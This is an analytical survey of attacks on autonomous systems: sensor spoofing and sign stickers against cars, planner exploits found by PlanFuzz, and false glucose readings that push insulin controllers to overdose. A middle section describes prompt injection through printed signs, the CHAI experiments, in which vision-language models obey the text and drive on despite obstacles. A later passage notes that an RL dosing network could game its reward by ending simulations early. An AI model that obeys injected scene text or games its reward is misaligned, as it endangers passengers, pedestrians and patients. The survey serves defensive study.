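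The multiplication also fails if one attack deceives both sensors. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a 3D-printed traffic cone whose shape hid it from both camera and lidar recognition, so the vehicle hit it. The shape affected both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections. A third sensor helps only if it responds to something the attacker hasn't changed.

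Inertial sensors measure a vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, so the laser pulses used to spoof lidar don't affect them. Nagata and colleagues use inertial sensors to detect lidar spoofing and limit the resulting error in position. Inertial estimates drift over time, so they can't replace lidar for long. Attackers can also disturb some inertial sensors with sound or electromagnetic interference, but they would have to spoof the lidar at the same time and make the false motions agree.

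Cars can also share what they detect with each other, which lets each one see around obstructions but exposes it to false reports. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests this in a simulator where the victim car reacts continuously to what it perceives. False data that made a neighbouring vehicle appear to be in the car's lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads and cut the car's speed by an average of 52% in one second. False data that made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact. The paper's defence detected the attack in all 22 runs, including those where the attack hadn't changed the driving.

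### Stickers on signs and commercial cars

Until recently, researchers had tested attacks on traffic signs mostly against academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested them on four car models sold in the United States. They don't name the four, but say the cars are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, from the 2023 or 2024 model years.

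The team focused on hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign keep a car from recognising it. They rebuilt three methods from earlier papers, because none of the original teams had released their code, and used each one to design stickers against two public recognition models. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. These five pairings of car and sign, tested with three methods and two models, gave 30 combinations.

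The researchers drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The stickers worked on all three passes in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, the only one that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs. None of the attacks worked against its speed-limit recognition.

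Overall, the attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. One of the two successes came from the method with the lowest published rate, 18.9%. The method with the highest, 89.8%, failed against all four cars tested, although it had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car.

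The 51.6% and 6.67% figures don't measure quite the same thing. The earlier papers generally counted how often a model missed the sign in individual video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole passes in which the car never showed the sign when it should have. Three passes are also very few. An attack that works half the time would fail on all three in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures could be attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues think more passes would be unlikely to change the results, because the car has many chances to detect a sign on each pass.

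The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four. The results also might not hold at normal speeds or in bad weather.

The researchers judged success by the car's display and didn't measure whether a car that missed a stop sign would have driven through the junction. A car with a good map might still stop, and Zhang and colleagues expect sign attacks to cause traffic violations mainly when the car has no map data to contradict them. The signs in this test were temporary, so no map showed them. Maps give less protection against invented signs, because a car must also obey genuine temporary signs that its map doesn't show.

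### Why inventing a sign is easier than hiding one

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars retained the sign on every trial, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars seem to store the sign's type and location until the sign is no longer relevant.

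This makes hiding a sign much harder. If the car detects the sign even once during its approach, it remembers it, so the attacker has to succeed at every detection. To invent a sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has n chances to detect the sign and the attack works each time with independent probability p. Then

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

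If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time has only about a 35% chance of hiding it all ten times (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An attack with a 10% chance of making the car detect a nonexistent sign each time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A sticker that works very well on single images may therefore be a poor way to hide a sign from a car, while a weak attack may be good enough to make the car detect a sign that isn't there.

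These results depend heavily on the assumption that detections are independent. The same sticker in the same light will often succeed or fail several times in a row. If all ten detections succeeded or failed together, both formulas would reduce to p, and memory would make no difference. Real attacks probably fall between full independence and this extreme.

It is also uncertain how many chances a car has to detect a sign. Wang and colleagues showed that a car can memorise a sign within one second, but not how much faster it could be. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If memorising takes a full second, the car has only about two chances, and an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time still succeeds about 81% of the time. If memorising takes a tenth of a second, the car has about 22 chances, and the attack's success rate falls to about 10%.

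A sticker's average success rate can also overstate how often it hides a sign from a car with this kind of memory. A sticker that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50%, but it never hides the sign from such a car, because the car has already stored it. Wang and colleagues account for this by multiplying success rates from successive stretches of road. They estimated that one method with an average success rate of 56.8% across distances would hide a sign for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time. The strongest method averaged 87.1% across distances but would hide a sign for a whole approach an estimated 45.1% of the time. Both estimates assume an attacker with full knowledge of the recognition model and average over a range of possible speeds and memorising times.

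However, memory can't fully explain the attacks' low success rate on commercial cars. Every attack also failed on the one car without this kind of memory, and the car that two attacks deceived had it. The commercial recognition models may differ too much from the public ones on which the researchers designed the stickers.

The formulas also predict that inventing signs will work better, and a later test on real cars supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that recognition software mistakes for signs. Two commercial cars displayed the false signs in 97% of passes, with ten passes for each arrangement. The researchers cleared the cars' memory between passes so that one success couldn't affect the next. In a survey of 121 people, only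 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, so a supervising driver might not realise what had caused the error.

The test on real cars was again what the dashboard displayed. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and for the older attacks in none. It recognised an older design only at short range, too late to affect its driving. One detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but it has to come early enough to change what the car does. These attacks all depend on misrecognition, unlike attacks in which a language model correctly reads a sign's words and treats them as an instruction.

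### From a fooled model to a crash

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as one in which the vehicle's behaviour departs from its functional or safety requirements. They narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers on attacks that caused such failures. They also filtered by journal, conference and topic, so the drop to 21 doesn't show how few attacks would work on a vehicle. But they discarded several relevant papers because the researchers had attacked a vehicle's model and not reported what the vehicle then did.

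A recognition error can cause a crash only if it lasts long enough, survives sensor fusion and changes the planned path, and if there is something for the car to hit. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a project in which researchers found that existing attacks for hiding objects failed against the full driving system. The researchers then raised the success rate by about 70% by designing attacks around the car's braking, steering and camera position. Low success rates for attacks designed only to fool a model may therefore understate what a more careful attacker could do.

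In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens after a patch has succeeded. They inserted errors as large as those caused by earlier patches into OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that people can install in ordinary cars. Without safeguards, all 360 attacked runs ended in an accident. Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs did, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly on a curve.

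The 100% accident rate applies only when the attack has already deceived the model, so it doesn't show how often a real patch would do so. The safeguard results are more informative. When the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, automatic emergency braking prevented every accident if it used independent data, but only 19.17% of accidents if it relied on the same false distance. This is strong evidence for independent sensing as a safeguard, though the researchers assumed in the simulation that the second source was reliable.

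Simulated drivers who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 40% of the accidents caused by false distances. They prevented 48.33% of the accidents caused by false steering, and 77.5% when they reacted in one second. Independent emergency braking prevented only 40.83% of the steering accidents because it isn't designed to keep a car in its lane.

Adding safeguards sometimes led to more accidents. When an attack falsified both distance and steering, drivers acting alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but drivers combined with emergency braking and limits on commands prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues blame emergency braking for overriding the driver, but their figures suggest another cause, because drivers with the command limits and no emergency braking prevented only 38.33%.

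*Beyond Crash* (2026) examines whether an attacker's car with a screen can lead another vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses, but the victim in its physical tests is a miniature car driving indoors, controlled by a model on a separate server.

| Test | Vehicle | What the researchers measured | What they left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four commercial car models at 5 mph | Whether the car displayed a real sign with stickers on it | Braking, normal speeds and invented signs |
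| Ma and colleagues | Two commercial cars | Whether the car displayed an invented sign | Braking on a real road |
| University of Florida | A vehicle at a test facility | False distances large enough to trigger braking | Success rates on named commercial systems, and crashes |
| *SLAMSpoof* | A lidar-equipped robot | Errors in the robot's estimate of its position | Collisions of a road car in traffic |
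| *Beyond Crash* | A small model car indoors | Whether the attack could steer the car | The effect on a full-size car with other sensors |

None of these tests shows how often an attack would make a commercial car crash in traffic, but researchers can safely measure how a complete car responds. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes tests at the Mcity test track in Michigan in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving faced a dummy vehicle turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road. The dummies rode on low platforms that a car can drive over without damage. The Tesla passed all ten tests, at about 20 mph and with no attacker. Researchers could repeat such tests with a deceptive sign or a false lidar signal to measure stopping distances and collisions directly.

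## Exploiting a vehicle's driving decisions

Some attacks work even when a car correctly detects every object around it, so more accurate sensors wouldn't prevent them. The car's planning software follows rules about when to stop, wait or give way, and an attacker who knows those rules can arrange a harmless scene that makes the car stop unnecessarily. Cars guided by models that read text may also read an attacker's sign correctly and obey it.

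### How PlanFuzz finds overcautious planners

Developers have good reason to make a planner cautious, because a fatal crash can end a company's driving programme, while a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers could exploit this caution. They looked for flaws in behavioural planning, the step that chooses between actions such as cruising, stopping and changing lane. The attacker in their threat model can't tamper with the car or its sensors, and may only do things that look innocent, such as leaving a box beside the road, parking a bicycle or driving behind the car.

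Their tool, PlanFuzz, searches for such scenes automatically. Most testing tools look for software crashes or collisions, and a needless stop is neither. The researchers therefore wrote rules, which they call planning invariants, of the form

safe to drive → the car does not stop

Each invariant specifies a driving situation, limits on the surrounding objects, and the expected behaviour. For example, if every stationary object is outside the lane, a car following that lane should keep going. If the planner stops anyway, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. Stopping for a box in the middle of the lane doesn't count as a flaw, because the car should stop.

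PlanFuzz adds random objects to a recorded drive, moves any that break the limits to the nearest allowed position, and runs the planner. Most scenes don't change the planner's decision, and the decision alone doesn't show which scene came closest to stopping the vehicle. PlanFuzz therefore checks the numbers that the planner compares inside the program before deciding. It keeps the scenes that bring those numbers nearest to the threshold, then alters and recombines them over many generations.

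A flaw in Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, shows what these numbers are. Apollo kept a fixed safety margin m from objects at the side of the road. If the lane has width L, the car has width W, and an object sits just outside the lane on each side, the planner treated the lane as blocked when

L − 2m < W

A 0.4-metre margin on each side leaves only 1.9 metres of usable width in a narrow 2.7-metre lane. Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner classified the empty lane as blocked and stopped the car permanently.

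Wan and colleagues found nine flaws in three planners: two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware.

| Situation | Software | What triggers the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |
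| Changing lane | Apollo | A vehicle following behind | The car never changes lane |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | Something in front of the stopped vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the crossing | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
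| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |

Eight of the nine flaws can keep a car from reaching its destination. In one flaw, an object off the road prevents the car from passing a stopped vehicle, which the researchers attribute to a probable programming error. They attribute the rest to overcautious settings or rules.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. But both tools started from recorded drives that had already led PlanFuzz to a flaw, so a search from scratch would take longer.

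During the search, the researchers gave the planners the exact position and size of every object, so recognition errors can't have caused the stops. They then tested three of the attacks on the complete driving software in a simulator. In one test, a car running Autoware stopped about ten metres short of two boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park, then ran Autoware on the sensor recordings. It detected both objects and planned to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw persists with real sensor noise, although Autoware wasn't driving the car.

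These planners used hand-written rules, so Waymo's neural-network planner may not have these flaws. A learned planner can still be overcautious, and its developers couldn't trace the cause to a line of code. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code. An attacker without it would have to experiment on passing cars, which is slower but requires no technical skill.

Fixing the flaws is harder than finding them. Apollo would need a margin below about 0.3 metres to drive through the 2.7-metre lane. That is probably fine when the car passes a box at walking pace, but very close when it passes a person at 30 mph. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, and leave the design to future work.

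### People who deliberately block robotaxis

Wan and colleagues suggested that a business rival might want to stop robotaxis. In Denver, a man has obstructed Waymo cars with his Toyota and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them about 30 times since the service began there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Police traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing service (Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026)), but this is weak evidence of a motive.

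*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who traps Waymo's cars with traffic cones. This works because the cars treat cones as the edge of a no-go zone. Prosecutors said they didn't believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage, but they are still looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo disagrees that there was no damage. It has had to take cars out of service and puts the cost at roughly $2,000.

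The Denver case doesn't reveal a planner flaw by Wan and colleagues' definition, since any car should stop when another one blocks its path. The robotaxi is more vulnerable than an ordinary taxi because it has no driver to get out and move the cones. The man only needs to know that the software will reliably stop the car.

Other people exploit the same reliability for amusement. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a September 2026 video in which a man hid behind a pole and repeatedly jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab correctly stopped each time, but a Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes.

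In a case closer to the PlanFuzz flaws, but with no attacker involved, a Waymo got stuck for more than ten minutes at cones that weren't blocking its way. Wan and colleagues suspect the planner was at fault because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly. The car called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and the company eventually sent a road crew. An attacker who saw video of the incident could try to recreate the scene.

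### When an unnecessary stop becomes dangerous

Many needless stops are only a nuisance. Motor1's "The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move" describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction before she called the police.

A sudden stop in fast traffic is a different matter. If two vehicles travel at speed v and brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap of at least

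v × r

where r is that driver's reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap is about 17 metres at 25 mph and 44 metres at 65 mph. Many drivers follow more closely than that on a freeway. Wan and colleagues give freeway exit ramps as an example of a place where an attacker might trigger emergency braking.

Even a gentle stop can be dangerous if it blocks somewhere critical, such as a fire station exit. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses with no attacker involved. The harm also depends on how many cars stop. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets, according to a letter from the mayor quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). An object left beside a busy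 road could have a similar effect if every passing robotaxi runs the same overcautious planner.

The passenger may be the person most at risk. Barmann also reports that in May a man spent about ten minutes in a stationary Waymo while two vandals attacked it and shattered the windscreen in front of him. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. A rule against driving towards people protects pedestrians, but it also lets an attacker on foot hold a passenger in place.

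### Why a vision-language model may obey a sign

Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. The model receives written instructions from the engineers and images from the cameras, converts both into the same internal form, and writes a response. Words in an image can therefore influence the response much as the engineers' instructions do. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for an attack that places text where a model will treat it as an instruction.

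In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that the failure occurs when the model reads text correctly but wrongly treats it as a command it should follow. They point out that filtering out malicious language wouldn't solve this, because even a polite sentence can be a command the car shouldn't obey.

A self-driving car can't simply ignore text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue et al., 2026) gives the example of a sign that directs a car to turn. The same words might guide the car around a roadblock or send it off a cliff, and nothing in the image proves who put the sign there. Human drivers face this problem too, but they can usually see when a turn leads over a cliff.

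### The CHAI experiments

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", tested how often deceptive signs could take over such a model. The attacker doesn't need access to the vehicle or the model's internal parameters, but can send the model test questions beforehand and knows the instructions its engineers gave it. Simple signs sometimes failed, so the researchers used an automated search to design better ones.

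The driving test used DriveLM, a research agent that shows a model six camera images, asks it a series of questions about the scene, and then asks what the car should do. The researchers digitally inserted signs into real driving photos and tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. An attack succeeded if the model chose the action the attacker wanted, such as driving on while pedestrians were crossing. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time on the photos used to design the signs, and just as often on new photos.

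For the physical test, the team put printed signs in front of a small robotic car indoors. Another small vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop.

| Test | Model | Attacker's command without a sign | Attacker's command with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new photos | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new photos | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
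| Robotic car, sign beside the path | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the path | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The rates of 87% and above apply only to GPT-4o. The InternVL results on driving photos are much weaker than they look, because that model chose the attacker's action a third of the time with no sign present. Adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points, and the margins of error overlap. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to deceive because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's reading could make it easier to deceive.

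In the robot test, GPT-4o noted in its explanation that moving forward could cause a collision. It still told the car to proceed because it gave more weight to the sign, which suggested that this was safe.

### How far do these agents resemble cars on the road?

DriveLM made single decisions about still photos, so the test doesn't show what would have happened as the car moved and took new images. The robot percentages also appear to count commands based on its camera photos, not collisions. However, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the printed signs overrode the car's navigation. In the clearest test of a whole manoeuvre, a simulated drone landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without one.

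Both driving tests used general-purpose models and only cameras. No CHAI experiment included the extra sensors and trajectory checks that back up Waymo's vision-language model. Burbano and colleagues didn't test models trained specifically for driving, but they doubt that such training alone would remove the weakness.

Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond GPT-4o and one team's method. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on a ground vehicle with a camera succeeded over 80% of the time as distance, lighting and motion blur varied. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models, some of them newer, for use in wearable devices and found that navigation and safety decisions were among the most vulnerable tasks.

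Chang and colleagues got a very different result. They gave models a user task and put conflicting text in the scene, and most models largely ignored the text. They criticise CHAI for asking the model an open question about what the vehicle should do, with no user instruction for the sign to contradict. The criticism is fair, and CHAI's high success rates probably depend partly on that question. But a car's planner has to answer much the same question at every junction, because a passenger who names a destination doesn't specify when to stop for pedestrians. Much of Chang and colleagues' testing also involved image editing and household tasks rather than driving.

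Ignoring text is also unsafe. In tests, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful warnings. A car that responded this way would resist a false sign but would also drive past a real warning about a closed bridge.

An attacker with access to the car's software could alter the written instructions directly instead of using a sign. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) simulates this attack on driving models, which might happen through a compromised navigation app, and finds that inserting a short phrase can override what the cameras show.

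### Which defences have researchers tested?

Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but they propose filters for text in images, training models to resist such signs, and methods with mathematical guarantees. UC Santa Cruz says the team also plans to study ways to authenticate written instructions and check them against the vehicle's mission. Authentication works when a device takes orders from a few known people, but the researchers doubt that it would work on public streets, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered.

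Chang and colleagues tested six existing defences and found that they blocked too many helpful cues. Their own design uses one model to identify text in the scene, another to judge whether to follow it, and a third to make the plan. With four leading commercial models, the system followed 97% to 100% of helpful cues and at most 3.3% of misleading ones. With DeepSeek-VL, a small open model, it followed only 38% of the helpful cues.

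The separate judge was essential. Without it, adding the model that reports text raised the rate at which Google's Gemini followed misleading text from 5.5% to 36%. Pointing out the text seems to have made Gemini more likely to follow it. Even the full system has to judge a sign by its content and surroundings, so a plausible false detour might get through.

### Would separate planning and collision checks stop these commands?

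In the robot test, a simple distance sensor that could apply the brakes could have prevented the collision, whatever was written on the sign. Liu and colleagues note that many attacks that succeed in text fail physically because collision limits block the action or the robot can't carry it out. When a language model proposes a plan and conventional software executes it, the software can reject a dangerous plan. This is a strong reason to think that CHAI's success rates overstate the danger to a well-designed car. But the protection disappears if the software accepts the plan by default.

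Suppose the model obeys the sign with probability p, and the check blocks a share c of the resulting commands. The attack then succeeds with probability

p(1 − c)

If p is 82% and the check blocks 95% of commands, only about 4% of attacks succeed. However, the attacker chooses the command. A check may block nearly every command to drive into a pedestrian but almost no commands to turn into an empty side street, because that turn is legal and nothing is in the way.

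Collision checks also do little to prevent needless stops. They are designed to keep a car from moving into danger, so they are unlikely to reject an order to brake. An attacker may also be able to delay a vehicle's response without triggering such an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long and respond late.

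Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that decisions that are each safe can add up to unsafe behaviour. Checking one action at a time can miss this. For example, an attacker could use a series of false detour signs to lead a robotaxi and its passenger to a place the attacker chose, without one illegal turn or near miss. To catch this, the software would have to compare the whole route with the passenger's destination and ask for help when the detours no longer made sense.

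## Manipulating automated drug dosing

False glucose readings can lead to an insulin overdose through a series of doses that would each be reasonable if the readings were true, much as a robotaxi can reach the wrong place through a series of turns that are each safe. The attacker's task is easier in one respect than with a car, whose software can combine several kinds of sensor. An insulin controller relies mostly on one number from one sensor and usually has no second measurement to check it against.

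### From a false reading to an overdose

If the glucose reading G is too high by ε, the basic dose calculation becomes

dose = (G + ε − T) / S − IOB

where T is again the target, S the effect of one unit and IOB the insulin on board. The controller therefore orders ε/S more insulin than the person needs. The pump delivers that amount accurately. Nothing after the sensor has to malfunction, so a self-test of the controller or pump would find no fault.

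A falsely low reading instead makes the controller give too little insulin or suspend delivery, so glucose rises. Both errors can be fatal, but Venugopalan and colleagues call low glucose the most serious health risk for people who take insulin.

Insulin acts slowly, so an excess dose is not immediately apparent. A controller that recalculates every five minutes makes at least a dozen more decisions before the first excess dose has its full effect. Normally, later readings would show glucose falling and the controller would reduce the insulin, but during an attack those readings may be false too. A low-glucose alarm that uses the same readings can fail to sound while the person's glucose drops.

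Tracking insulin on board gives some protection. The controller calculates how much insulin is still active from past doses, so this figure stays accurate even when the glucose readings are wrong, and each excess dose reduces the next one. But the controller subtracts this figure from an inflated estimate of the person's insulin needs, so it replaces the excess insulin as the body absorbs it.

Someone who feels shaky or confused may distrust the display and do a finger-prick blood test, which doesn't depend on the CGM. This check is probably the best protection most users have, but it doesn't help much while they are asleep.

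### Why small errors matter when they persist

Every glucose sensor is slightly wrong most of the time. Controllers tolerate this well when one reading is a little high and the next a little low, because the extra insulin and the missing insulin roughly cancel, but they don't cancel when the errors are all in the same direction.

Suppose each reading has an error of typical size σ. If the errors are random and independent, their sum after n readings is usually about σ√n. If they all point the same way, the sum is σn. Over six hours, or 72 readings, the one-directional errors add up to about eight times as much as the random ones. The integral term in a PID controller does this addition in order to remove lasting gaps between the measured and target values.

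Feedback limits the damage to some extent. Let g be the person's real glucose, and suppose the sensor always reports g + ε. The controller adjusts the insulin until the reading reaches the target:

g + ε = T, so g = T − ε

The person's real glucose settles below the target by the size of the error, while the display shows it exactly on target. This may do no harm on a quiet day, but it reduces the safety margin between the target and dangerously low glucose. A long walk or a late lunch that the person would normally tolerate could now cause a dangerous low.

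This limit holds only while real glucose still affects the reading. If false values replace the measurement completely, the controller has no feedback, and only its record of insulin on board and any cap on doses restrict how much it delivers.

### False readings, altered settings and attacks on a model

Niu and Lam distinguish between attacks on the sensor, the controller and the pump. They divide controller attacks into changes to the algorithm and changes to its configuration, meaning the stored settings for a particular person.

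A changed setting can produce exactly the same dose as a false reading. Lowering the stored target by ε has the same effect as raising the reading by ε:

(G + ε − T) / S = (G − (T − ε)) / S

The person is more likely to notice the attack if only the target has changed. The CGM still reports the true glucose, so the display is right and the low-glucose alarm works. A false reading can cause the overdose while also making the display wrong and keeping the alarm from sounding.

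An altered sensitivity setting behaves differently again. If the controller uses S′ in place of S, the dose is wrong by

(G − T)(1/S′ − 1/S)

This is zero when glucose is on target and grows as glucose moves away from the target. Comparing the stored settings with the clinician's record would reveal either change, whatever the person's glucose level.

In the basic formula, an error of ε in the reading always changes the dose by ε/S, but in a learned model such as a neural network, the same error may barely change the dose in one situation and change it greatly in another. An attacker can search for the situations where the model responds most. Venugopalan and colleagues also consider a model that already contains hidden malicious logic, in which case an attack can work even when the readings are accurate.

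| Attack | What the attacker changes | Glucose shown to the user | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reading | The measurement before it reaches the controller | Usually false | A blood test with a separate meter |
| Altered setting | The stored target, sensitivity or similar value | True | Comparison with the clinician's record |
| Adversarial input to a learned model | Inputs chosen because the model overreacts to them | Slightly false | Comparison with a simpler dose calculation |
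| Malicious model | The model itself | True | Comparison with a simpler dose calculation, or inspection of the software |

### The Imperial College and Nanyang experiment

It would be unethical to test such an attack on a patient, and a pure simulation leaves out the real sensor and its wireless link. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (September 2026), Bird, Mohan and colleagues connected a real sensor to a simulated patient. The team was mainly from Imperial College London and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

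Their test rig works as a loop. A computer model of a person with type 1 diabetes calculates a new glucose level every minute. Two small laboratory pumps mix glucose solution with a salt solution to match that level, and the mixture flows past a commercial CGM. A smartphone passes the CGM's readings to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller. OpenAPS calculates a dose, which the computer model uses to calculate the next glucose level. The loop contains no physical insulin pump and no insulin.

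Bird and colleagues checked the parts of their rig separately before running any attack. They had adapted the established UVA/Padova simulator to run minute by minute, and they compared it with the original on 30 virtual people with three meal scenarios each. The glucose values typically differed by 0.036 mmol/l for children and 0.022 mmol/l for adults, well below the 0.1 mmol/l steps in which CGMs report glucose. The sensor responded about 2.4 minutes after the rig changed the concentration. Some delay makes the rig more realistic, since a sensor in the body also lags.

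They measured sensor accuracy with the mean absolute relative difference, or MARD. For J readings, each compared with the simulated patient's true glucose at that moment,

MARD = (1/J) Σ |reading − true value| / true value

In the main experiment, one virtual adult ate one meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate, and the team repeated the run three times. Without an attack, the MARD averaged 3.6%. In the attack runs, the researchers' own smartphone app replaced the true readings with higher ones for part of the time. The MARD rose to 18.8%, and OpenAPS recommended more insulin, although no change in the simulated patient justified it.

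The attack occasionally lapsed, and the true readings that came through matched the solution in the rig. The sensor was therefore still measuring glucose correctly while the system reported false values. Bird and colleagues note that sensors usually shut down when they detect abnormal or very rapid changes, but this one kept running. They also say the same method could lower the reported glucose, which would risk too little insulin. They told the manufacturer about the attack.

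This is good evidence that false data can pass from a real CGM through a phone to a working controller and change the dose. The evidence about injury is much weaker. Bird and colleagues describe the possible result as life-threatening, which is a reasonable inference from what excess insulin does, but they don't report how low the virtual patient's glucose fell. They reported zero time below the target range when they tested OpenAPS without an attack, but unfortunately gave no comparable figure for the attack.

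Testing one adult and one meal also doesn't show how the risk varies. A child, a person asleep or someone who has just exercised might respond differently. The UVA/Padova model contains 300 virtual people, so the team could test some of this without new equipment. Commercial controllers may limit doses more tightly than OpenAPS did here, and a real person might notice symptoms and eat something, but the lapses probably weakened the attack. The paper doesn't give the distance from which an attacker could reach the wearer's device, so it's hard to judge how practical the method is outside a laboratory.

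Bird and colleagues treat a MARD below 20% as meeting a clinical standard for sensor performance, so the sensor under attack, at 18.8%, would still have met it. MARD averages errors over time and ignores whether the readings are too high or too low. Two sensors can therefore have the same MARD even if one sensor's readings scatter harmlessly around the true value and the other's are always high. This makes a low MARD weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a sensor.

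### Early results on learned dosing models

OpenAPS calculates doses with predefined equations. Researchers have also tried neural networks, partly because they might handle meals that nobody announces.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Fox, Lee and colleagues trained a network by trial and error on simulated patients. Every five minutes, it used the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to choose the next dose. The researchers scored it with a risk function that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose, so that 70 mg/dL counts as badly as 280 mg/dL. Across 30 simulated patients, the network roughly halved the median risk score compared with conventional controllers, from 8.34 to 4.24, and cut total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6.

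Those gains are very large, but the scoring could have taught the network to drive glucose to extreme levels. Every score was negative, and a simulation ended early when glucose reached an extreme, so the network could have achieved the best total by ending the simulation early. Fox and colleagues added a large penalty to prevent this. They also let the network deliver roughly a normal meal's worth of insulin in a single five-minute step. The network needs doses that large to respond to unannounced meals, but allowing them leaves less protection if the glucose readings are false. The study did not test an attacker.

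A year later, *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) attacked a neural-network insulin controller in software. The network's inputs were 37 past glucose values and 37 past insulin values. Two other networks estimated the lowest and highest safe doses, and the system would raise an alarm if the main network's dose fell outside that range. The researchers used an optimisation program to look for small input changes that would raise the dose without crossing the upper limit.

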